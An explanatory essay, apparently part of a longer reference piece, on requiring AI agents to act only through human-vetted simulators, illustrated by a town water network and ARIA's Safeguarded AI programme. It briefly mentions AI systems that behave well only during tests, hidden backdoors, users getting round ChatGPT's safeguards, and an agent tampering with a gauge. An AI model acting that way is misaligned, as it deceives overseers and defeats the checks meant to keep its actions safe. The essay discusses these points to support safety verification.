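# Should AI agents act only through human-validated simulators of their environment?

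## What it means to act through a simulator

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. Some agents work only in software. Others run laboratory robots, chemical plants or cars, where a bad action can be expensive and hard to undo. Long before AI agents existed, engineers usually handled this problem by trying things out on a model first. A simulator is a model written as a program, which people can run step by step in place of the real environment. Some AI safety researchers want to make this practice a rule for autonomous agents, requiring them to plan and act only against a model of their environment that people have built or audited, and never on the basis of a model they learned for themselves.

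Requiring AI agents to act only through human-validated simulators can mean several things, which place quite different demands on an agent and its owners. To see the differences, suppose a town's water utility lets an agent control its pumps and valves. Every hour the agent reads the pressure gauges, flow meters and tank levels, then sets pump speeds and valve positions to keep every tap supplied and the electricity bill low. The utility's engineers already have a hydraulic model of the network, probably in EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA says engineers worldwide use it to size pipes, schedule pumps and tanks, and prepare for emergencies.

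### Agents, models and twins

At any moment $t$ the network is in some state $s_t$, which includes every flow, pressure and crack in its pipes. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$, which is whatever the gauges show, and chooses an action $a_t$. The network then moves to a new state with probability $P^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets out the loop in this form, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from its observations. $P^*$ describes how the network really behaves, and nobody knows it exactly. A world model is anything that stands in for $P^*$ by predicting what will follow from an action.

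Researchers have not agreed on a narrower meaning of "world model", according to the Shanghai roadmap. In the wide sense, EPANET and a neural network trained on ten years of pump logs are both world models, but they are very different to inspect. An engineer can open the EPANET file and read a particular pipe's length, diameter and roughness, and the formula that turns them into lost pressure. A world model learned from data can't be read line by line like this. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in terms of assurance, saying that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator rests on assumptions about its data and how far it generalises.

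A vetted simulator is one that human experts have examined and tested against reality for a stated use. A hand-written simulator may be unvetted, such as an EPANET model of a water network that nobody has compared with the real network since the mains were replaced. Experts could also, in principle, vet a simulator with some learned parts.

"Digital twin" is a narrower term than "simulator", although vendors often use the two loosely. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a particular system, is continually updated with that system's data, can predict, and informs decisions. Data from the physical system must update the model, and the model's output must in turn change the physical system, either automatically or through people.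 An EPANET file with last year's demand figures therefore does not qualify. EPANET-RTX, an extension that connects the network model to live operating data and keeps calibrating and testing it against them, meets the first requirement. The second is met when an operator or an agent acts on the result. The report also records a common sentiment among the experts consulted that the publicity about digital twins exceeds the evidence of success.

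The National Academies distinguish three activities that support any claim that a simulator is trustworthy. Verification establishes whether the program correctly solves the model's equations. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification estimates the size of possible errors in the predictions and traces them to their sources, such as the unknown roughness of a sixty-year-old pipe. The developers' notes for EPANET contain an example of verification without validity. In its older mode, the program assumes that customers draw their full demand whatever the pressure, so it can show customers receiving all the water they want at points where the pressure is negative, which is physically impossible. The program solves its equations correctly, but those equations don't describe a network that is short of pressure. The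 developers have since added an option in which delivery falls as pressure falls.

### Four jobs for a simulator

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model: planning, learning from imagined experience, and evaluation. Here we split evaluation in two, making four uses in total, because testing an agent once before release is a very different burden from checking each of its actions for as long as it runs.

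A simulator can also be used to train an agent before it is deployed. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to the town's agent. Language models turn descriptions of local events into demand forecasts, and a smaller machine-learned controller uses those forecasts to set the pumps and valves. The controller was trained on simulated episodes in EPANET by shifting its parameters slightly in random directions and using the change in cost to decide which way to move them. A controller trained this way no longer needs the simulator once deployed, but it keeps any biases it learned there. EPANET is also awkward to train in. It was designed for what-if studies of scenarios fixed in advance, as *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of reinforcement-learning benchmarks, points out, and the many runs that training needs take a lot of computation.

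When the simulator is a planning model, the agent uses it each time it makes a decision. The agent simulates several candidate pump schedules over the next day, compares the predicted pressures and costs, carries out the first step of the best schedule, and repeats the process an hour later.

In a pre-action check, the proposed action can come from any source, such as a language model, a trained controller, or a human, and the simulator is used only to decide whether to veto it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the simplest form of the procedure, which is to apply the action to a shadow copy of the world, evaluate the result, and roll the copy back. Checking can overlap with planning, because an agent that keeps resubmitting proposals until one passes is in effect searching through the simulator, as a planner does.

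Finally, a simulator can serve as a test environment. Before release, developers run the finished agent through simulated pump failures, heat waves and fires, and compare the outcomes with a pass mark. After release, the agent operates without the simulator.

### Three readings of the rule

Each reading of the proposed rule makes a different job compulsory.

Under **STRICT**, the agent's only planning model is the vetted simulator. The most natural standard of vetting comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees relative to an explicit world model. The paper ranks world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 is no world model at all, level 1 is a trained black box, and level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models that people can test against known science.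 At level 3, human domain experts have fully audited the causal models, even if a machine helped to write them. Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics, and level 5 needs no model because the safety specification holds in every possible world. STRICT needs something like level 3 or better. It also goes further than the paper by restricting what the agent plans with, whereas the paper is agnostic about how the core AI system was created, so long as someone can verify the system or its output against the world model.

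For the water agent, STRICT means that every pump schedule comes from a search through the engineers' hydraulic model. The language models in *WaterAdmin* would be a problem because the plan depends on their demand forecasts, which are unaudited predictions about the world. Any shortcut that replaces the simulator would also need its own vetting. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a surrogate, a model trained on EPANET's output to estimate the simulator's state. An agent that planned with the surrogate would again be planning with a learned world model, even though the training data came from EPANET.

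Under **check**, the agent may plan as it likes, but every consequential action must first pass a test in the vetted simulator. An early version is the "gatekeeper" in the *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The gatekeeper is itself an AI, whose job is to understand an agent's effects on the world and keep the agent within agreed limits. ARIA hoped for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. By May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

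To apply CHECK, the utility has to decide which actions count as consequential. Shutting down a pumping station surely counts, but adjusting a valve by two percent may not. The utility also needs a safety specification that states precisely which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. For example, it could use the limits in *WaterAdmin* and require the pressure at every monitored point to stay between 20 and 100 pounds per square inch for the next 24 hours. Finally, it needs a fallback for when no proposed action meets the specification. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design for industrial plants in which one agent simulates the proposed actions and another approves them or sends them back with reasons. If no safe plan emerges in time, the plant's safety system takes control.

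*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes a Google system in which every block of commands for a laboratory robot must pass a virtual run in a digital twin. In one run, the simulator rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the agent switched to seven. In another, the commands passed the simulator, but the robot failed to dilute the dyes correctly. It was supposed to halve each dye's concentration at every step, but for three of the four dyes it managed a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. A person watching the video found that the tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye settled and some tips pressed shut against the floor. The digital twin tracked volumes and geometry but not how well liquids mix.

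*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared ways of checking agents' proposed actions on a simulated chemical plant in 20 fault scenarios. With no agent intervening, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With three of the four language models tested, agents under some form of validation reduced this to between five and eight. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no validation, seven with fixed rule-based checks, and 15 when another language model judged its proposals, so a poor checker can be worse than none. The digital twin in these trials matched the plant exactly. This makes the checking methods easier to compare, but it means the trials didn't test the most important difficulty for CHECK, a simulator that is wrong.

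Under the **TEST** reading, developers must train or test the agent in the vetted simulator before they release it, and afterwards it acts on its own. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) recommends something similar. It says developers should validate a learned environment for its intended use and then, unlike TEST, also validate the simulation-trained system in the real world before it goes into service.

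TEST is the easiest reading for the utility to satisfy, and *WaterAdmin* nearly satisfies it already, since Wen and colleagues evaluated it in EPANET on a standard 97-node network. The utility would still have to repeat the test on a model of the town's own network. Somebody would also have to decide what violation rates are acceptable, because even in the simulator the best version had rates of about 15 percent for the lower pressure limit and 8 percent for the upper one.

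Nothing stops a regulator from imposing all three readings at once.

### What the hydraulic model leaves out

At each time step, typically an hour, EPANET balances the flow at every junction against the pressure lost along every pipe. What it leaves out matters under every reading of "acting through a simulator". For example, it takes demand as an input. The EPANET manual's *The Network Model* explains that an engineer enters an average demand for each junction and a list of multipliers for the hours of the day, and the pattern repeats when it runs out. If half the town turns on its sprinklers after a televised match, the simulation includes that surge only if someone entered it.

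EPANET also has no equation for when a pipe bursts. The user can imitate a leak by attaching an "emitter" to a junction, with outflow $q = Cp^{\gamma}$ for pressure $p$, but has to supply the location and the coefficients. If the agent proposes a pump start that would overload a corroded main, the simulation shows higher pressure and an intact main, so the action passes. EPANET assumes pipes are always full, which stops being true when a burst main drains.

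The simulator also relies on gauge readings for its starting state, and these can be wrong. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) lists faults such as excess noise, readings that drop to zero in a power failure, and offsets proportional to the true value. A check that starts from a false reading can give the wrong result even if the calculation is correct. Even with accurate gauges, the simulator won't match the network exactly. The same paper assumes, as a realistic case, that a calibrated model is still off by up to 5 percent on pipe parameters and 10 percent on demand.

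More data would help only in part, because these omissions are hard to distinguish from one another in the control room. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* that demand surges, drifting sensors and wrongly set valves all produce signals that look like leaks. They took 194 audited leak repairs from a Chinese utility and computed the pressure change that each leak would have caused. The median was about 0.002 metres of water, against an assumed measurement noise of 0.15 metres. A digital twin updated from pressure gauges would therefore miss most of those leaks, however sophisticated the updating method. The flow into each district was more informative, and in a simulated replay it pointed to the right district for 85 of the 194 leaks.

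Good engineers add bursts, surges and dead gauges to the simulator as extra scenarios, but this protects only against the problems they thought of.

Researchers fall roughly into three camps on this rule. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings should act only through vetted models. Their call for world models with formal guarantees also appears among the research directions in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that agents should learn their simulators from logs of real interaction rather than use hand-coded ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) and researchers at the University of York treat simulation as one piece of evidence among several, to be combined with run-time monitors, which compare observations with the model's predictions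 during operation and react when the two differ.

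## The case for acting only through vetted models

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, proposed dividing a powerful AI system into separate parts in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). One part would learn a world model from scientific data and find out from people what they want, another would use that model to plan, and a third would act in real time. His example of such a separation was MuZero, a program that plans its Go moves with a model it has learned. Nobody can read MuZero's model, though, and Dalrymple wanted one that people understand as well as they understand existing science.

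This is the purest form of STRICT, because the world model is the planner's only source of information. The attraction is that if the water agent's model contains pipes, pumps and tanks but not the wiring of the pressure gauges, the agent can't plan to make a gauge read high. It might still damage a gauge by accident.

The plan depends on three main hypotheses. The first, "Scientific Sufficiency", is that people can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for the task. The second, "Deontic Sufficiency", is that they can describe in the model's terms what must not happen for the future to be safe. The third, "Model-Checking Feasibility", is that a formally verified program can put reliable limits on how often a trained policy goes wrong. He found all three plausible, and argued that if one were false, people would discover it before deployment, so the plan would end as "a flop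 rather than a catastrophe". That argument is convincing for Model-Checking Feasibility, since a failed proof search produces no proof. It is less convincing for Scientific Sufficiency, because a model can satisfy every reviewer and still lack something important, and the problem may not show until the system is operating.

In 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, generalised the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The framework allows any kind of agent, so it is closer to CHECK than to STRICT.

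### Why not just test the agent?

Developers usually try a model on many inputs before release and hire people to provoke it into bad behaviour (red-teaming). These tests can reveal problems, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers learn little when no failures are found. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Worse, somebody could plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger, or a system could recognise tests and behave well only during them.

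Proponents of vetted models accept that tests have some value. If a driverless car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same. But people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, and then the estimate would no longer apply. Proponents expect such shifts with powerful AI because it will itself change the conditions it works in.

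Testing without a world model is also limited because a verifier can check only how the agent's outputs relate to its inputs, while the safety of a pump command depends on what the water does next. The utility could try the command on the real network, but it is unlikely to do that with the commands that worry it most. It tries those in EPANET instead, so its conclusions depend on a world model. I think this is the paper's best argument, because it applies to everyone who tests agents in simulation, including people with no interest in proofs.

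One argument for acting only through vetted models is a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison slightly overstates the role of theory, because engineers also learned from the collapses.

### From a pipe model to a certified policy

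The original Safeguarded AI thesis, which davidad wrote for ARIA, describes the workflow in the most detail. For the town's water supply, the workflow would go roughly as follows.

The engineers start with their hydraulic model. Language models read the pipe drawings, repair spreadsheets, pressure logs and scientific papers, and propose changes to it. Engineers review every change, and a version-control system records who approved what. The thesis limits the AI used at this stage to roughly human-level ability, though the final agent may be far more capable than people. Every later step relies on the audited model as its "root of trust."

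The model also has to represent what the engineers don't know. They can give a probability distribution for some unknowns, such as the roughness of an old pipe. They may have no sensible odds for others, such as whether a contractor left a valve shut last spring, so the model includes both possibilities and the policy has to be safe under each. Statisticians call the first kind Bayesian uncertainty and the second Knightian uncertainty.

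Next comes the safety specification. In simplified form, the thesis asks for

$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C, \pi) \le p,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $I$ is the set of conditions it might start from, and $p$ is the highest risk that people will accept. For the town, "unsafe" could mean a breach of the pressure limits. An engineer can't settle $p$ alone. The hospital, the fire brigade and the residents have a stake in it, and the thesis sets aside a whole strand of work for how such groups should decide. A specification can also compare the agent with doing nothing. In one of davidad's examples, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed must stay below one in 10,000.

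Developers then train the policy and search for a proof at the same time. If the verifier finds a starting condition under which the policy fails, they add that case to the training. A successful search produces a proof certificate, which is an argument that a simple program can check.

A toy case shows what a certificate does. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the town draws between 50 and 120 cubic metres an hour. The pump delivers 150 an hour, and the policy is to run it for the next hour whenever the tank holds less than 400. The certificate is the claim that an hour which starts with at least 200 cubic metres in the tank also ends with at least 200. Checking it takes two steps:

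- If the tank starts with 400 or more, it loses at most 120, which leaves at least 280.
- If it starts with between 200 and 400, the pump is running, and the tank gains at least 30.

So a tank that starts above 200 never falls below that level, however demand varies and however long the policy runs. A tester who tried only the lowest and highest demand in each hour would need $2^{24}$ runs, nearly 17 million, to cover one day.

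A proof about a whole network with a neural controller would be much longer, and people would use AI to find it. Checking the proof is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people needn't trust the system that found the proof or even follow its reasoning. They do have to trust the model and the specification. The proof about the tank assumes that the town never draws more than 120 cubic metres an hour. If demand rises to 200 when a televised match ends, the tank loses 50 cubic metres an hour even with the pump at full capacity. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that case.

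Finally, the utility deploys the policy for a limited period, with run-time monitors and a backup controller in place. When the period ends, the utility must recertify the policy or switch to a safe mode.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the beginning. Developers have to repeat expensive tests for each new AI system, but they can reuse a specification and a verification method across many systems. That is plausible for the proof tools but less so for the model, which somebody has to update as the utility lays new pipes. The approach also has political advantages. A regulator who thinks $p$ is too high, or 120 too low, can point to the line and object. Rival companies or states could also check each other's certificates without much mutual trust, which Dalrymple and colleagues compare to inspection in nuclear treaties.

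### What an audit adds

For the water network, the paper's six levels of world model look like this:

| Level | What the guarantee rests on | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model | A controller trained on pump logs, with its assumptions about the network buried in its weights |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts pressures from past readings |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known ones | A system that proposes hydraulic models, tested by whether it gives reasonable weight to the standard equations of pipe flow |
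| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A hydraulic model whose equations, pipes and demand assumptions engineers have all checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | The same model, with a proof that its simplifications hide nothing physics allows |
| 5 | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world | A guarantee about the commands alone, such as a maximum pump speed |

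Level 5 shows that a high level isn't always useful. A cap on pump speed holds whatever happens in the pipes, but people can't infer from it whether the hospital has water.

The important boundary for the proposed rule is between levels 1 and 3. A black-box simulator and an audited one may predict last year's pressures equally well but give different predictions when the agent does something new. Suppose the operators have always switched on pump B when demand was high and pressure was falling. A network trained on the logs may associate pump B with low pressure, and an agent planning with it might switch the pump off to raise the pressure. In a causal model, pump B raises pressure because a person specified that pumps do so. Learned models can also get this right if their data include enough deliberate experiments, but Dalrymple and colleagues worry that many machine-learning methods are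 confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

An audited model is also easier to repair. EPANET's developers could find the demand assumption that caused problems at low pressure and add an alternative. A black-box simulator has no explicit assumption to find, but its owners can add training data and see whether the fault goes away.

Level 3 is harder to reach for anything more complicated than pipes. The paper accepts that engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand when an AI deals directly with the economy, an ecosystem or human users. Its main suggestion is that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes its own uncertainty. The result could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The paper also allows different levels within one system, with rigorous models of the sensors and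 looser ones of society. For people, the model can allow for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. But a guarantee that depends on several models is only as good as the weakest of them, and for most ambitious uses of AI that will be one of the looser models.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complicated or too chaotic to model accurately enough, even in principle.

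One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take that into account. They illustrate this with a simple bound. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it stays right for $n$ steps is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with at least this probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. An agent that acts every hour reaches those points in about four days and six weeks. After a year, or 8,760 steps, the bound is below 0.0002. To guarantee 99 percent for the year, the utility needs an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 870,000, or roughly one model error per century.

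This is a lower bound, and the real chance of staying safe may be far higher, because many wrong predictions are harmless, such as a pressure that is slightly off in the middle of the permitted range. But the bound relies on knowing the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If the engineers know only that each step, taken by itself, has a 0.001 chance of error, the guaranteed minimum is $1 - n\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps.

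Using one-day deployments and renewing the certificate every morning doesn't help by itself. The bound for one day is about 0.976, which leaves a risk of up to 2.4 percent, and that risk recurs each day. Daily renewal helps if the engineers use the previous day's readings to correct the model.

Establishing a bound on $\varepsilon$ is harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.001, the utility would need about 3,000 representative hours without an error, or four months. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 870,000 would take some 300 years. This is much the same difficulty as the one raised against testing agents, though it may well be smaller for the model. Engineers can test a hydraulic model in pieces, for example by measuring friction in a laboratory pipe or comparing pumps across hundreds of towns, which nobody can do with an opaque agent. But tests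 on ordinary days don't show how often the model is wrong once a planner starts looking for unusual schedules.

The engineers could also make $\varepsilon$ smaller by making the model vaguer. If it allows demand of up to 200 in any hour, it covers the match. But 200 is more than the pump can deliver, so no policy for the toy tank can pass unless the engineers can also say how long such surges last. A reader who summarised the plan in the comments under davidad's post thought most of the work would be in choosing the set of models. It must be wide enough that any dangerous policy fails in at least one model, and narrow enough that useful policies still pass. The reader thought that if this can work at all, there should be a small toy example of it working, and reported that davidad seemed to agree. The reply about uncertainty is therefore logically correct, since the guarantee can include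 complexity as a number, but the argument doesn't show that this number will be acceptable.

They also reply that in many of the worst scenarios, an AI gets out of control by reliably carrying out complicated plans. It could hardly do so in a world nobody can predict, so they argue that if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument counts against the claim that good models are impossible in principle. It gives much less support to the claim that people could audit such models, since the accurate model might exist only as the AI's own weights, which is level 1 at best. The paper says there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour. An attacking AI also needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about the harmful effects of every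 plan it might approve. And plenty of harm requires no accurate model. For example, an agent can burst a corroded main because it doesn't know about the corrosion.

The last reply is that the objection applies to every method of making AI safe. All of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be false, and with a world model those beliefs are at least written down. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

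The part about writing assumptions down is persuasive, and the history of EPANET's demand equation supports it. Still, a document lists only the assumptions its writers noticed. The hydraulic model depended on mains not bursting, whether or not anyone wrote that down. The other part is true of guarantees, but safety measures can differ greatly in how many assumptions they rest on. A relief valve that opens at 100 pounds per square inch depends on a spring and a little maintenance, and it works whether or not anyone foresaw the match. A critic can accept that all methods rest on assumptions and still prefer those that rest on fewer. People who treat simulation as one piece of evidence start from roughly that position.

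Together, the replies refute the claim that modelling is hopeless and give the utility a decent reason to prefer an audited model over a black box of similar accuracy. They don't show that an audited model of a new domain will be accurate enough, and the only way to find out is to build one and use it.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme was meant to put this approach into practice. Its early 2024 thesis set out three strands of work. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and certificates. A machine-learning team would adapt frontier AI to write models, search for proofs and train policies that could pass verification. Other teams would apply the results to a real operation, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain.

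The applications were chosen cautiously. Suitable domains had to be well understood scientifically, not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and already controlled in some way that the new methods could improve on. Preferably, they would be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts." A water network would have met these criteria fairly well.

The larger political hope in the original thesis was that rival developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The restrictions would have to last less than 15 years, and the restricted systems would have to deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under those conditions, davidad argued, keeping the agreement could be in each party's own interest.

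By April 2025, nine British research teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

ARIA then stopped the machine-learning strand, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. He wanted to broaden the mathematical toolkit instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall as its first demonstration,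 partly because power grids and water systems now use the internet to send data that used to travel on dedicated wires.

ARIA next dropped the second round of funding for physical applications. According to its programme page, the reason had little to do with modelling. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might choose not to make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had turned out to be wrong. Teams already at work could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few of them.

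In spring 2026 davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years and became its technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). By then he had also changed his mind about the danger. In *Dialogue* (2026), a published conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he called the problem of making AI behave well "much much easier than I had thought", because language models seemed to understand goodness well. Alfour disagreed about what the models had understood. Interviewed by Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, davidad put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he still considered unacceptable. If he is right, a rule like STRICT is less urgent than it looked in 2022, but this doesn't affect his arguments about proofs and models.

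In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann no longer relies on international agreement about gatekeepers and aims instead to make society more resilient. The £18 million has gone to the toolkit. Much of the original technical plan remains, including the common modelling language, the certificates, the small trusted checker and the tools for people to audit specifications. Physical systems, such as "water and wastewater operations", are still planned for later. The programme ends in late 2027.

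The programme has not yet produced what its founders most wanted to show, an AI agent running a critical physical system under a quantitative guarantee. ARIA cancelled the most relevant experiment before anyone ran it, citing the speed of AI progress and the politics of its release, so the lack of a result does not mean that the experiment failed.

The new starting point is cybersecurity, where the modelling problem is much easier. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals covers only attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, and describes the possible attacks as bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable, unlike a town's demand for water. Software with formal proofs has also withstood expert attackers in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, even on a helicopter with a crew. The obstacle has been the labour these proofs require. The proof for seL4, the small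 core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI is now reducing that labour. In a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf language models wrote provably correct programs for 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight such projects. Even for software, it does not treat a proof as conclusive, because the specification may be incomplete, the list of possible attacks may have gaps, or an assumption about the hardware may be false. The call therefore reserves one week in every eight for an independent team to try to break what the others have proved secure.

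## The case for letting agents learn their own models of the world

People may be able to list every kind of attack on a computer, but nobody can list everything a town might do with its water or a pedestrian might do at a kerb. Researchers who favour learned world models think agents in such settings will have to learn their models from data. They think a rule like STRICT would either make those agents plan with a bad model or keep them out of those settings altogether.

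### What hand-written simulators miss

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Sherry Yang, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that AI systems became superhuman at Go and competitive programming, where practice is quick and mistakes do little harm. Practice on a robot or in a laboratory is slow. An agent that practises in somebody's live account may move real money, and the water agent can't be allowed to cause low pressure just to learn about it.

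Agents traditionally practise in hand-written simulators, but Yang considers these brittle. Robots trained in them meet images and physics that differ from the simulated ones, and scientific simulations often leave out something that matters in the experiment. She would instead train the simulator on records of real interaction. Her world model predicts the next state, the reward, and which tasks are likely to come up. She would also have it predict the cost of each action, so that an agent can try cheaper actions first.

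A learned model appeals to the town because it can include effects that no engineer has noticed. It trains on records from the flow meters, which recorded every past surge in demand, including those that no engineer thought to enter in EPANET.

Yang also gives a technical reason for not training on the real system. When feedback is slow, the agent has changed by the time the results arrive. Learning algorithms correct for this by multiplying each old result by the ratio

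$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)},$$

which compares how likely the new and old policies are to take that action. If each update made an action 10 percent more likely, the ratio after 50 updates would be about 117, and a few old results would swamp the rest. A fast simulator avoids the delay. This is a good argument for simulators, but it applies to EPANET as much as to a learned model.

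Yang's argument about updating is more specific to learning. She would use every real result to improve the world model as well as the agent, as in Dyna, a design that the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton published in 1991. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* supports this, since physical systems keep changing while a fixed training set does not. But it also warns, in the same passage, that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in the training data. If the hospital's main has never burst, the logs contain no example of a burst, though an engineer can at least add one to EPANET by hand.

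Driving has both problems. A hand-written traffic simulator needs rules for how people behave, and no set of rules covers everyone. Developers can use a model that learns the behaviour from recordings instead, but the Shanghai roadmap warns that a model can generate strikingly realistic video and still be an unreliable simulator, because it loses track of things that are out of view. If a cyclist rides behind a parked van and never reappears, the video may still look perfect, but a car that practises in it will learn that hidden cyclists disappear.

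### From logs to a plan

Each entry in the utility's log contains an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ that the operators took, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The simplest way to learn a world model is to train a neural network $f$ to make the error

$$\lVert f(o_t, a_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible across the whole log.

This works for a few dozen gauges. With cameras, the network would spend much of its effort on details that nobody can predict or needs to, such as the ripples on a reservoir. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, therefore prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ first compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, and the network predicts the next list:

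$$\lVert f(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

$E$ could make this error zero by turning every observation into the same list, but the result would be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to driving, calls this representation collapse. Developers prevent it by adding a term to the training objective that favours keeping information. LeCun says models of this kind can already flag physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

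To plan, the agent runs candidate actions through the model. In the toy tank from the previous section, the pump delivers 150 cubic metres an hour and the safe minimum is 200 cubic metres. The tank now holds 260, and the learned model predicts from the time of day that the town will draw about 90 in the next hour and 110 in the hour after.

| Pump | Predicted level after one hour | After two hours | Hours of pumping |
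|---|---|---|---|
| On, on | 320 | 360 | 2 |
| On, off | 320 | 210 | 1 |
| Off, on | 170 | 210 | 1 |
| Off, off | 170 | 60 | 0 |

"On, off" is the cheapest plan that stays above 200, so the agent switches the pump on. An hour later the gauge reads 300 instead of 320, because the town drew more than expected. The agent plans again from 300. Switching the pump off would now leave 190, so the agent keeps it on.

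An agent that planned with EPANET could do all of this too. But a learned model can also be trained on the missing 20 cubic metres, so if Tuesday evenings keep running high, its forecast for them will rise. Engineers can recalibrate EPANET as well, but only by changing quantities that somebody has already put in it.

### LeCun's fixed constraints

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion for world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In a lecture at Brown, he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His objection has force even for those who don't share his low opinion of language models. In many domains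 no audited simulator exists, so the practical alternative to a learned world model is an agent with no explicit model.

For safety, LeCun proposes letting the agent learn how the world works while fixing in advance what it may do. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is hard-wired, so training can't change it. It measures immediate trouble, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a behavioural constraint. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The planner looks for actions that keep the total low. In a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts this with fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to correct language models' behaviour.

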